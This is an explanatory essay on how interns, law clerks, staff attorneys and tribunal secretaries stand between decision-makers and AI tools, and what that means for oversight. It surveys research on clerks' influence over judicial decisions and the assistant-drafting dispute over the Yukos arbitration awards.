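# Hidden intermediaries between human overseers and AI systems

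## Who stands between the responsible person and the AI system?

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something goes wrong. In courts, arbitration and government offices, the obvious overseer is the decision-maker, the person in whose name the decision is issued, who may never use the AI tool. A junior assistant, the operator, may run it and pass the result up. If the people affected by the decision don't know about the assistant's part in it, the assistant is a hidden intermediary. The oversight chain runs from the tool to the operator, then to the decision-maker, and on to the parties, the public or the higher body that can challenge the result.

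In a routine example from an American trial court, a defendant wants a case dismissed because the plaintiff delivered the lawsuit papers after the deadline. The judge has a law clerk, a recent graduate who researches and drafts for the judge, and an intern who is still at law school. The clerk asks the intern when a court may excuse late delivery. The intern asks a chatbot, gets back four paragraphs citing five earlier cases, and cuts them to half a page. The clerk works the half page into a draft order. The judge reads the draft, changes a few sentences and signs the order, which goes to both sides with only the judge's name on it.

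Everyone in this chain works from what the last person handed over, and some information is lost at each step. The intern sees the question as typed and the full answer, but not how the chatbot arrived at it. The clerk sees only the intern's half-page note. If the intern asked for cases that excuse late delivery and never asked for cases that refuse to, the clerk can't tell. The clerk also doesn't see any caveats the intern cut, and won't know a chatbot was used unless the intern mentions it. The judge sees a finished draft in the clerk's prose and can open the case file and read the cited cases, but isn't given the intern's note or the chat. The parties and any appeals court see the order and the public file.

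None of this requires bad faith, and some of the loss is easy to repair because anyone along the way can look up the five cases. That would expose any citation that refers to a nonexistent case or attributes words to a real case that doesn't contain them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers judges in England and Wales and their staff, lists made-up cases, citations and quotes among AI "hallucinations", the usual word for false or misleading output. But looking up the five cases would not reveal a more important sixth case that the chatbot left out.

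People also tend to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, which is called automation bias. In a chain, a clerk or judge who doesn't know that a machine was involved can't correct for this bias, and will probably trust the draft as much as they trust the assistant. The example is realistic. Two US federal judges had to explain error-ridden orders in 2025, and one blamed an intern's use of AI and the other a law clerk's, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

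### The people in the middle

No statute defines an American law clerk's duties. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), clerks carry out their judge's instructions, and no two judges use them in quite the same way. Typically they research the law, write memos that prepare the judge for a hearing, draft orders and opinions, edit the judge's own drafts and verify citations. Many judges also discuss pending cases with them. Most clerks stay a year or two, though some judges keep a permanent clerk, who may have more influence. Because clerks typically check the citations, the clerk who wrote an invented case into the draft in the example above is also the person who would normally catch it.

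Other lawyers work for the court as a whole. Each federal court of appeals has an office of staff attorneys, whose work includes handling filings from people without lawyers, many of them prisoners. These filings are often handwritten and hard to follow. A staff attorney works out whether a letter amounts to an appeal, researches the issues and recommends what the judges should do. If the letter raises nothing the court can consider, the staff attorney may have authority to tell the writer so directly. In trial courts with many prisoner cases, "pro se" law clerks, named for litigants who appear without a lawyer, screen complaints and prepare orders for the judge, including dismissals. A summarising tool seems an obvious fit for this volume of reading, and these litigants are poorly placed to notice a mistake.

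European courts have the same role under a dozen titles, including *référendaire*, *greffier*, *Gerichtsschreiber* and judicial assistant. In *The Role of Judicial Assistants* (2019), the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE) surveyed its member states and found large differences in practice. Assistants draft judgments in many countries, but Andorra, Ireland and the United Kingdom reported that theirs take no part in drafting. In a few countries, assistants conduct hearings and work on minor cases. At supreme and constitutional courts, they often summarise incoming applications and suggest which ones the judges should take up. The Council says that all assistants must "support judges in their role, not replace them". The European Convention on Human Rights entitles parties to a tribunal, and assistants are not part of it.

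According to the Council's opinion, very few member states collect any data on how useful their judicial assistants are, so even the court systems that employ them know little about their contribution. The opinion also leaves out undergraduate interns, even those who help judges with their cases, which would exclude the one person in the example who used the chatbot.

International courts organise judges' drafting help in several ways. At the Court of Justice of the European Union, each judge has a personal office, the *cabinet*, and can work with the same assistants for years. The European Court of Human Rights draws on a pool of lawyers who work with different judges, and the International Criminal Court builds teams around particular cases. How well a judge knows the drafter's habits, including any use of AI, presumably depends a good deal on the court's system.

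Tribunal secretaries and secretariats are intermediaries outside the courts. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a binding decision from private arbitrators, whom they usually help to choose. A tribunal secretary assists the arbitrators, officially with administration and often with research and drafting too. The parties are paying for the arbitrators' personal judgement, so a secretary who contributes to the reasoning affects what they are paying for. A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation. The World Trade Organization's Secretariat, for instance, supports the panels that rule on trade disputes between governments. Panellists serve for a single case, while the Secretariat's staff stay on and remember earlier ones.

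None of these assistants has formal authority, which is the legal right to decide the case. They may still have some real authority, meaning effective control over what the decision-maker chooses.

### Why their work is confidential

Court staff keep quiet about their work because their employers require it, not because they have something to hide. The Federal Judicial Center instructs American clerks that they owe their judges complete confidentiality in case-related matters, including the judge's instructions and legal assessment of a case. They may not comment on the judge's opinions even after publication, but they may report misconduct by their judge or anyone else. The CCJE extends the obligation to people inside the courthouse, such as the court's president and managers. In American law, Sorenson (2008), in *Are Law Clerks Fair Game?*, concluded that the relationship between judge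 and clerk is widely recognised as uniquely confidential, but that courts should remove lingering doubt by expressly recognising a limited legal privilege for it.

One reason is the secrecy of deliberation. Judges need room to try out a view and drop it. If a losing party could later question the judge about what went on in chambers, no judgment would be quite final, and the threat of questioning could affect how the judge decides the case. The Boston Bar Association's *Privilege Precludes Asking What Was the Judge Thinking* states the rule that a judge speaks through her decisions and in open court. A clerk who talks would open the judge's deliberations to the same questions.

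Another reason for confidentiality is that it encourages frank advice. An assistant who expects a memo to be published will write it more cautiously. In the United States, the deliberative process privilege gives government officials a similar protection by shielding advice and recommendations that come before a decision. *Sierra Club v. U. S. Fish & Wildlife Service*, a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains the theory that publicity might inhibit frank written discussion and so lead to poorer decisions. *Transparency and Authority in Appellate Decision-Making* (Bernard, 2008) points to a testable assumption behind every privilege of this sort, which is that people who can speak freely will produce results that benefit society generally.

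Some courts also want to speak with one voice. The Court of Justice of the European Union deliberates in secret under its statute and publishes a single judgment. *A Kaleidoscope of People* notes that nobody can tell from the judgment who agreed and who dissented. The judges serve renewable six-year terms, so secrecy lets them vote against the wishes of a government that has a say in their reappointment. The Loop's *The Dilemma of Dissent* notes that a published split may make the losing side doubt that the judges got the law right, but the prospect of public dissent may force the majority to argue better. A memo showing that an assistant had recommended the opposite result would raise similar doubts.

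These reasons were developed for human assistants and apply only partly to AI. Publicity can't make a chatbot less candid, so the frank-advice argument doesn't justify keeping its answers secret. But a clerk who types "find authority for denying this motion" has revealed which way the judge is leaning. The case for secrecy is therefore weak for the machine output in a stored chat but strong for the traces of deliberation in the operator's questions.

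### What the signature is supposed to guarantee

Confidentiality on this scale is tolerable because somebody visible answers for the result. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions, challenge the answers and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a reversed decision or bad publicity. Consequences need not follow, but if they aren't possible, the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone isn't accountability on this definition either, because publishing a document doesn't put it before anyone with the standing to question it.

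A judge's written reasons explain and justify the decision, the losing party can challenge them on appeal, and a higher court can overturn the result. The questioning is unusually narrow, however, because lawyers can challenge the written reasons but the secrecy of deliberation prevents them from asking how they were produced. This works well enough if the reasons are the judge's own, or if the judge has examined them closely enough to adopt them. The CCJE therefore insists that judges command the law and the facts so that their decisions "remain fully theirs".

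When many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to establish who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Hierarchies usually deal with this by having the person at the top answer to outsiders for everyone, while subordinates answer to their superiors. Courts follow this pattern. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary states that judges in England and Wales are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name", whoever prepared it. The arrangement depends heavily on superiors holding subordinates to account, and a judge can do this with a clerk or an intern only for conduct the judge knows about, or at least knows to ask about.

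### Where oversight rules put the human

Most thinking about human oversight starts from the simpler case of one person dealing directly with one system. The standard labels, "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command", specify where people take part in a technical process, as *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) observes. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), research has concentrated on giving users enough understanding of a system to decide well. This focus makes sense if the user makes the decision, but when an intern uses the system and a judge decides, a clear explanation on the intern's screen doesn't help the judge.

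Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the roles in human oversight "remain unclear", and they distinguish the people who do a task with an AI system from the people who oversee it. In their medical example, a radiologist uses a tool that flags bleeding on brain scans, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for the tool getting worse over time. They expect oversight to be spread over several people and layers, and think it often has to be in order to work. A chain is therefore not a defect in itself. They also read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring "natural persons", in the plural, to oversee high-risk systems, so the law does not necessarily require a single overseer.

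But Gaube and colleagues require oversight to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns people to it, trains them and tells each one what to watch. The overseers must also monitor the system's operation and output, understand enough to recognise trouble, and have the power to act. The judge in the example has only the power to act. A judge who doesn't know that a chatbot supplied the research is reviewing a clerk's draft, which is useful but isn't oversight of AI in this sense. The clerk, who might have been the overseer, doesn't know either. The intern knows, but hasn't been assigned to oversee anything and may not have been trained to.

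### Hidden from the public, hidden from the judge

An intermediary can be hidden in two ways, which call for different remedies. First, the public may not see the assistant, as when the judge knows who did the research and drafting but the parties don't. Clerks and secretaries have long worked this way, and official guidance largely accepts it. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, judges in England and Wales are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. If the secrecy goes too far, the remedy is for the decision-maker to tell the parties or the public who or what helped.

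The decision-maker may not know that AI was used. A judge, for example, may know the assistant but not the assistant's tool. The reasons for confidentiality don't justify this, since they all protect the judge's deliberations from outsiders, not the assistant's methods from the judge. The remedy is internal disclosure, in which the operator tells the decision-maker that AI was used, and how. The English guidance points in this direction, but it leaves the judge to start the discussion with clerks or other staff who use AI in their work for the judge, and a judge who doesn't know they are using it has no particular reason to do so.

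Either condition can occur without the other. A judge may know that a clerk uses a chatbot and tell nobody, and a court may name its clerks on every judgment while its judges don't know how those clerks use AI. But judges can disclose AI use only if their staff tell them about it. A judge may sincerely assure the parties that no AI went into an order and be wrong because an intern didn't think the chatbot worth mentioning.

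## How much do law clerks shape what judges decide and write?

Most research on this question concerns the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices usually have four clerks each for a year at a time. A clerk there might affect which cases the Court hears, how a justice votes, or how the opinion explaining the result is written. One kind of influence doesn't imply another. The justices normally vote in private soon after the lawyers argue a case, and one of them starts work on the majority's opinion only after that vote, so a clerk could write an entire opinion without having changed anyone's vote. A clerk could also persuade a justice to switch sides without drafting any of the opinion.

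Control over an opinion's wording still matters because lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's reasoning as well as its results. An unnecessarily broad phrase can therefore settle later cases that nobody had in mind at the time.

### Who writes the opinions

Stylometry uses statistics to identify authors from their habits of wording. It relies mainly on function words such as "the", "of" and "which", because writers need them whatever the subject and rarely think about them. The classic example is the *Federalist* papers, essays from 1787 and 1788 in favour of the US Constitution. Historians long disagreed over whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve of them. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace assigned all twelve to Madison, partly because Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly used it at all.

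To attribute a text in this way, a researcher measures how often known authors use each function word and looks for the author whose rates best match those in the disputed text. This is hard with clerks, because outsiders rarely know which opinions a particular clerk drafted. Researchers therefore usually test whether the opinions one judge signs vary more than one person's writing would.

Suppose a judge signs two opinions of 5,000 words each and uses "which" 60 times in total. A writer with steady habits would use it about 30 times in each. If the real counts are 45 and 15, each differs from the expected count by 15. The test squares that difference to get 225, divides by the expected 30 to get 7.5, and adds the results for the two opinions to get 15. Random variation would typically produce a total of about 1. Repeating this calculation for every word on the list and every opinion, then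 dividing the total by the number of independent comparisons, gives a variability score. A score near 1 fits one writer with fixed habits. But even a judge who writes alone will probably score higher, because a tax case and a murder case need different wording, so it makes more sense to compare judges' scores with each other than with 1.

Rosenthal and Yoon's *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions* (2011) applies this reasoning to 63 function words. Its premise is that the more a justice delegates, the more mixed the style becomes. Because clerks turn over every year, the style of a justice who leaves the drafting to them should vary from year to year as well as within a year. In *Judicial Ghostwriting* (2011), a companion article for lawyers, Rosenthal and Yoon reported that recent justices, with few exceptions, vary more than their predecessors on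 both counts, and concluded that justices increasingly rely on clerks to write.

That conclusion depends on the premise, which researchers can check only where they know how a justice's office worked. *Ghostwriters on the court?* (Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman, 2002) analysed the first drafts that Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall circulated to their colleagues during the term that began in 1985. Powell's procedures called for him and several clerks to work on every opinion, while Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to clerks. According to Rosenthal and Yoon's summary, the more involved justice produced the more consistent text.

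This supports the premise, but only for two justices in a single term. Powell's opinions might also look uniform because several clerks revised each draft and their habits averaged out, even if Powell wrote little of the prose. A mixed style is therefore stronger evidence that several people wrote a judge's opinions than a consistent style is that the judge wrote them.

Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, analyzed all of the Court's decisions. They found a "style of the time", in that justices write more like their contemporaries than like justices of distant periods. As clerks took on a larger role, individual justices became less consistent in style from year to year, which agrees with Rosenthal and Yoon, while the Court as a whole became more uniform. Both changes would make sense if young lawyers with similar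 training were drafting in every justice's office.

Other things changed over the same decades, including the mix of cases and the conventions of legal writing, so a long-run trend alone can't show that clerks were the cause. Not every study finds the trend, either. In a student thesis, *Supreme Court Opinion Authorship Attribution on a Case-by-Case Basis*, Phillips assigned authorship opinion by opinion and found little evidence that justices delegate more as they age or that delegation has grown over recent decades.

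Newer work uses language models in place of word counts. The Supreme Court leaves 10–15% of its opinions unsigned. In *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil*, Avraham, Sharan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices from 1994 to 2024 to identify the justice probably responsible for each unsigned opinion. According to Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions* (2025), the model identified the right justice 91% of the time on opinions whose authors were known. A random pick among nine sitting justices would be right about 11% of the time.

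The 91% result is good evidence that justices' offices differ from one another, but little evidence of who in each office writes the opinions. The "known" author of a signed opinion is only the justice whose name is on it. A model could succeed by recognising an office's habits, such as a preferred way of citing cases or a favourite legal theory, which each group of clerks learns from earlier opinions. Those habits could keep an office's style stable even if four new clerks wrote all its opinions each year.

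Stylometry can't show what instructions a judge gave a clerk either, because a clerk who writes from a detailed outline and one who works out the argument alone may leave the same stylistic traces. Lawyers have still relied on the method in litigation, most prominently in the Yukos dispute, where one side used it to argue that an assistant had drafted much of an arbitration award.

### Do clerks change votes?

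Comparing clerks' politics with justices' votes proves little on its own about the clerks' influence. Justices tend to hire people who agree with them, so liberal justices with liberal clerks would cast liberal votes even if the clerks had no influence. According to the New York Times, the liberal justices John Paul Stevens, David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg together drew over two-thirds of their clerks in the six years ending in 1998 from the chambers of appeals judges whom Democratic presidents had appointed.

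In *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, Peppers and Zorn (2008) gathered the party loyalties of 532 former clerks and tested whether justices' votes varied with their clerks' politics after controlling for each justice's own ideology. Justices with more Democratic clerks were more likely to cast liberal votes, and those with more Republican clerks were more likely to cast conservative ones. Peppers and Zorn estimated this effect at roughly one-third of the effect of the justice's own ideology, which is large given that the clerks were recent graduates on one-year contracts.

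The estimate of clerks' influence is only as reliable as the control for the justice's own ideology. A justice who moves left over a career will probably vote more liberally and also hire more liberal clerks. If the measure of ideology misses that shift, the estimate will attribute to the clerks a change that began with the justice. Bonica and colleagues raised this problem with the earlier design and designed their own study to avoid it.

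In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) used the fact that justices hire clerks well before the term in which the clerks serve. The choice of clerks can reflect a justice's outlook at the time of hiring, but not later changes in it. If the justice's votes then shift towards the politics of that year's clerks, like-minded hiring is a less plausible explanation. The researchers measured clerks' politics by matching clerks to public records of political donations.

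They found a modest influence overall. An earlier version of the work, *Do Law Clerks Influence Voting on the Supreme Court?* (2016), estimates that a justice would cast about 4% more conservative votes in a term with his or her most conservative clerks than in a term with the most liberal ones. With about 70 cases in a term, that is at most three votes. Most changes of clerks would matter less, since this estimate compares the two extremes of one justice's hiring.

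Bonica and colleagues found that clerks had substantial influence in cases that were high-profile, legally significant or close. The effect was largest in these cases, where justices presumably pay most attention. If busy justices were handing decisions over to clerks, it should be largest in the dull cases, which a justice would be happiest to hand over. Bonica and colleagues therefore think that clerks persuade justices rather than decide for them. This seems the more natural reading, although a small push is also most likely to change a vote when a case is close.

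The design is imperfect because a justice whose views are already shifting may hire with the new views in mind, and because a lawyer's donations in middle age are a rough guide to that lawyer's politics as a clerk. A larger limitation is that both studies can detect influence only when it runs in the direction of the clerk's politics. They can't detect the influence of a clerk who notices that a lawyer has misread a statute, or who misses a precedent that would have changed the result. Clerks could therefore have a small partisan effect but a large effect of other kinds. Those other kinds matter more for the oversight of AI, because mistakes such as passing on a chatbot's bad research aren't political.

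Before the lawyers argue a case, a clerk often gives the justice a bench memo, which sets out the issues and may suggest questions to ask. Johnson, Stras and Black (2014), in *Advice from the Bench (Memo)*, compared the memos that Justice Harry Blackmun received with the questions he then asked in court, and found that he often followed the advice. His clerks may have suggested what they knew he would want to ask. Still, Blackmun asked the questions himself in public, and the lawyers answering them had no way to tell which ones a clerk had suggested.

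### Which cases the Court hears

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases. Someone who lost in a lower court files a petition asking the justices to take the case, and at least four of them must agree. SCOTUSblog's *Legal scholarship highlight* reports that the Court has over seven thousand files to evaluate each year and gives close attention to sixty to eighty cases. About one petition in a hundred succeeds. A justice who gave each petition fifteen minutes would need 1,750 hours a year, which is close to a full-time job.

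Since the 1970s most justices have pooled their clerks to share this work. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all the participating justices. This pool memo summarises the facts, the lower court's ruling and the arguments, and recommends whether to take the case. The justices then discuss only the petitions that at least one of them has put on a "discuss list", and the Court rejects the rest.

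For most petitions, then, one clerk's summary may be the only account that several justices see. According to SCOTUSblog, William Rehnquist worried that clerks might have too much influence even before he joined the Court, well before the pool existed. The political scientists Artemus Ward and David Weiden, who surveyed former clerks for their book *Sorcerers' Apprentices*, went further. They describe clerks as "a permanent bureaucracy of influential legal decision makers" in a passage quoted in The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court*. According to the A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield?*, much of what outsiders know about the Court's clerks comes from clerks' own recollections. Some clerks may exaggerate their own importance.

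Records of how justices voted on petitions are a better test, but frequent agreement with the memos would show little about clerks' influence. Most petitions are weak, most memos recommend turning them down, and a justice who had never seen the memo would usually do the same. Black and Boyd (2012), in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, pointed out that earlier studies of clerks had not controlled for other factors that would have led a justice to act the same way. They used Blackmun's private papers to account for the justice's initial inclination in each case.

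Black, Boyd and Bryan (2014), in *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks*, examined petitions that reached the discuss list from the 1986 to 1993 terms. Justices were more likely to follow a recommendation if it matched the other cues in the memo. For example, a disagreement between lower courts is a standard reason to take a case, so advice to reject the case would look odd in a memo that reports one. Justices were also significantly more likely to accept a clerk's advice to take a case if the clerk worked for an ideologically close colleague rather than a distant one.

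This looks like sensible behaviour by people who know they are reading advice. The justices check the recommendation against the rest of the memo, and they trust it less when the source may not share their priorities, which they can judge only because they know whose clerk wrote it. Checking the recommendation against the memo has a weakness, because the same clerk chose what the memo includes. If it doesn't mention that lower courts disagree, a recommendation to reject the case will seem consistent with everything else in it.

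The sample probably leaves out the cases where clerks matter most. Petitions reach the discuss list only if at least one justice thinks they are worth discussing, and a memo that makes a good petition sound hopeless may keep it off the list. Such failures are difficult to study because the Court ordinarily gives no reasons for refusing a case, and nothing happens afterwards.

### Staff attorneys and the appeals few people read

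Supreme Court justices hear few cases and have some of the best young lawyers in the country to help with them. The federal courts of appeals handle tens of thousands of cases a year, and staff attorneys screen many of them. Typically, a staff attorney reads an appeal, decides it looks straightforward, and sends a panel of three judges a memo with a proposed ruling. The judges may decide the case from those papers without hearing the lawyers argue.

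Such cases usually end in an "unpublished" opinion. Despite the name, most of these opinions are now online. They are still not binding precedent, so later courts needn't follow them (Varsava, 2024, *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status*). They make up the large majority of federal appellate opinions, and many are short and carry no judge's name.

The legal scholar Penelope Pether, a fierce critic of this system, argued in *Sorcerers, Not Apprentices* (2007) and earlier work that judges had in effect handed over much of their job to clerks and staff attorneys. The people who received this lesser form of justice, she said, were disproportionately the least powerful, such as prisoners and others without lawyers. In her view, unpublished opinions helped conceal the practice because few people had reason to read them closely.

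Most of these appeals are probably easy. The law is settled, the appeal is weak, and judges who spent a day on each would have no time for difficult cases. But the staff attorney often makes the first judgment that a case is easy, and a panel that receives a two-page memo treating an appeal as simple has little reason to question that judgment. Varsava's data also give some reason to doubt that whether an opinion is published depends only on the case. With other factors held constant, opinions by men were more likely to be published than opinions by women, and opinions by white judges more likely than opinions by Black judges.

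Pether's charge is mainly structural, and measurements of staff attorneys' influence comparable to the Supreme Court studies are hard to find. Stylometry is little help with a two-page ruling that no judge has signed. Even for signed opinions, researchers have only begun to analyse some appeals courts in this way. *The Law as Language* (2026) presents the first computational text analysis of opinions by judges of the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases among others, and describes itself as "unabashedly descriptive". The best evidence on assistants therefore comes from the Supreme Court, where they have the fewest cases and the closest supervision. Their influence is presumably greater where judges have less time per case, but scaling up the Supreme Court findings would not be a sound way to estimate it.

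### Dutch courts, where the assistant sits in the room

The Netherlands is a useful comparison because its judicial assistants are publicly visible. An assistant acts as the *griffier*, or court clerk, at a hearing and sits near the judges, and the *griffier*'s name appears in the judgment. Many assistants make a career of the job, so an assistant may have been at the court longer than the judge.

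For *In the Shadow of the Judge* (2017), the legal sociologist Nina Holvast observed and interviewed judges and their assistants in Dutch district courts. She found that, besides keeping the record, assistants often prepared memos on the case before the hearing, joined in the judges' deliberations and wrote the first draft of the judgment. Judges made the final decision, but assistants could have considerable influence on it, depending on the type of case, the assistant's experience and the particular judge. Assistants tended to be more involved in preparing administrative cases, where a citizen challenges a government decision, than criminal cases.

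Fieldwork like this can record things that votes and word counts miss, such as an assistant speaking up in deliberations and the judges changing their minds, but it can't yield a figure to compare with Bonica and colleagues' 4%. It also suggests that making assistants visible does not make them less influential. Someone at a Dutch hearing can see the assistant and later read the assistant's name, but doesn't see the memo or hear what the assistant says during deliberations.

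### The case for the judges

Judges and many scholars object to calling clerks ghostwriters because, they say, a judge decides the case, tells the clerk what the opinion should say, and revises the draft until it is right. Rehnquist came to hold a similar view. In *The Supreme Court* (1987), written after he had become chief justice, he described discussing a case with a clerk, who then wrote a first draft for him to edit. He saw nothing improper in this as long as the justice controlled the reasoning and the result.

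Before his study with Zorn found that clerks affect votes, Todd Peppers defended the justices in a history of clerkships. A review at History News Network (2006) reports his view that justices know far more law than the novices they hire and are far more practiced at making decisions. A clerk is more likely to help as an extra pair of eyes, for instance by pointing out something the justice has overlooked. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because in the history he was denying *undue* influence. The political scientist Lee Epstein, speaking to the New York Times, compared clerks' influence on justices with that of graduate students on professors and congressional aides on members of Congress.

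Some people want clerks to have influence. According to SCOTUSblog, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn thought a young assistant was the best available remedy for the hardening of an older judge's mind. A judge who never changed position after talking to a clerk would not be making good use of the clerk.

The evidence on votes fits this defence fairly well. Clerks seem to matter most in the cases that justices have the strongest reasons to think about, as one would expect if clerks were arguing and not deciding. Justices also discount advice from ideologically distant offices, which suggests that they read pool memos with some care. Powell's procedures are a good example of the supervised drafting that judges describe.

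The defence fits less well with Marshall's reputation for leaving the writing to clerks and with the growing variability in Rosenthal and Yoon's data. Here it depends on how much the justice revises, and the published opinion doesn't show whether the justice rewrote half of the draft or fixed two commas. Comparing clerks' drafts with final opinions would show this, but the drafts stay in the judge's papers, which may become available decades later or never.

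The defence is also of limited use outside the Supreme Court. It describes a judge who gives instructions before receiving a draft. In a court of appeals, a staff attorney may write a memo before any judge has thought about the case, so the judge is responding to a proposal. The former federal trial judge Shira Scheindlin told the ABA Journal, in *Who or what is to blame*, that "at the end of the day, the judge is responsible for the final opinion". She is right about responsibility, but a judge who had barely read the opinion would be equally responsible for it.

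### Looking for AI in the text

Researchers can test an opinion for traces of a chatbot as well as traces of a clerk. AI-text detectors are classifiers trained to tell machine prose from human prose. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. Pangram splits each document into segments, classifies each one, and reports the share of text it flags as AI-generated. In 2021, before chatbots were in general use, that share was close to zero for every source. By early 2026 it averaged 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing.

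The American results varied a lot. *Military Review*, an army journal of essays, reached 10%, but the detector found no signal in AI-related documents from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that rewording can defeat detectors and that a high score may reveal more about how an organisation produces documents than about its senior officials. They recommend using the scores to choose where to look more closely, not to accuse the author of a particular document.

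Evidence about AI-generated text is better for court filings than for judges' opinions. In *Pro Se Automation*, Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) filed in federal courts from 2019 to 2026. The share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from essentially zero to more than 18%. Tests of judges' opinions are at an earlier stage. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite an informal one that J.-S. Denain of the research group Epoch AI posted on social media in March 2026.

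Even a reliable detector might not show where in an oversight chain a text originated. A flagged paragraph in an opinion could have come from the judge, a clerk or an intern, or from a lawyer's filing that the judge had copied. The detector would also miss many of the cases that matter. In the late-delivery example, the clerk may have written every word of the draft order, even though the research behind it came from the chatbot.

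AI also undermines the older method. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) argues that the study of authorship for legal purposes must adapt to "increasingly complex chains of human and machine authorship". Rosenthal and Yoon's variability score, for example, rises when several people with different habits write for one judge. If they all drafted with the same chatbot, their prose would probably become more alike and the score would fall. A judge who delegated everything could then look like one who wrote alone.

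## What came of disputes over who drafts arbitration awards and trade rulings?

Even strong evidence about who wrote a decision may not be enough to overturn it, as Russia found in the Yukos dispute. Russia used stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, to challenge arbitration awards worth about $50 billion, the largest sum arbitrators had ever ordered anyone to pay. An award is the arbitrators' decision, and they have a duty to make it themselves. Russia argued that the Yukos tribunal had broken this duty by letting its assistant do too much.

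### The assistant who billed more hours than the arbitrators

Yukos was a Russian oil company that went bankrupt in 2006 after the government made enormous tax demands on it. Three of its shareholders had begun arbitration in The Hague two years earlier, under a treaty that protects foreign investments in energy. In July 2014 the arbitrators, Yves Fortier, Charles Poncet and Stephen Schwebel, unanimously ruled against Russia. They found that it had used the tax demands to destroy the company, acquire its assets and remove a political opponent of President Putin.

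Fortier chaired the tribunal and had an assistant, Martin Valasek. According to Russia's court papers, as summarised in Živković's *The Challenge of the Yukos Award*, Fortier told the parties in October 2005 that Valasek would help with administration and act as a point of contact. By the end of the case Valasek had billed 3,006 hours. He billed 381 of them in the first phase, which dealt with whether the tribunal could hear the case, and the other 2,625 in the second, which included the main hearing and the drafting of the awards.

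The three arbitrators averaged 1,661 hours each in that second phase, so Valasek worked about a third of the total hours for the four of them. Russia said administrative work couldn't explain his hours, because two staff members of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, had already billed more than 5,200 hours as the tribunal's secretaries. Valasek's fees were €970,562. *The Fourth Man*, a critical commentary on a trade law blog, puts them at about ten times the annual salary of a US Supreme Court clerk.

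Russia asked for a rough breakdown of what Valasek had done. The tribunal and the Permanent Court of Arbitration refused, saying the details would compromise the confidentiality of the tribunal's deliberations. Russia then turned to two linguists, Carole Chaski and Walter Daelemans, who compared the awards' chapters on Russia's preliminary objections, its liability and the amount it owed with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. According to Puertas and Álvarez's *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, Chaski attributed at least 60–70% of these chapters to Valasek and Daelemans at least 41%, both with more than 95% certainty.

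The gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on either. An opposing expert also criticised Chaski's method, and the comparison might misattribute passages written by someone outside the group of four, such as a party's lawyers. Still, both linguists attributed a large part of the most important chapters to a person the parties had known as a contact.

Fortier denied the allegation when Venezuela was trying to disqualify him as an arbitrator in an unrelated case. He wrote that Valasek "did not write the tribunal's reasoning and conclusions". *The Fourth Man* points out that no section of the award, which runs to more than 600 pages, is labelled "reasoning" or "conclusions", so the denial doesn't settle which pages Valasek drafted.

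### Why the awards survived

The first Dutch court to hear Russia's challenge annulled the awards in 2016 without deciding the question of the assistant. It ruled that Russia had signed the energy treaty without ratifying it and so had not validly agreed to arbitrate. The Hague Court of Appeal disagreed in February 2020, so it had to consider Russia's other objections, including the one about Valasek.

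The court avoided the argument over linguistics by assuming that Valasek had made major contributions to the three chapters, but Russia still lost. The court reasoned that linguists could say who had probably written a text, but not whether that person wrote "on his own authority or on the instructions" of somebody else. The arbitrators would have seriously breached their duty if they had delegated the substantive decisions to Valasek or given him final responsibility for part of the awards, but his drafting was not enough to prove that they had done either.

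The court rejected Russia's suggestion that a secretary could perhaps write memos summarising the facts and the law, but that the arbitrators had to write the decisive parts of the award themselves. It said that arbitrators must check an assistant's text "for correctness and completeness", whether it is a memo or a draft chapter, and that they take responsibility for it if they then adopt it, with or without changes. Russia had not shown, or even argued, that the arbitrators accepted Valasek's drafts indiscriminately.

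The court's point about memos was reasonable, since a clerk's memo can influence a judge as much as a draft can, and banning only drafts would probably move that influence into the memos. But this could equally be a reason to worry about both memos and drafts.

Russia's remaining evidence was circumstantial, and the court would not draw the inferences Russia wanted. The court said that organising the parties' arguments and sources in a case this size was not simple and could take a great deal of time, so Valasek's hours didn't prove that he had helped to decide anything. It also did not treat the refusal to itemise the work as an admission that he took part in the deliberations.

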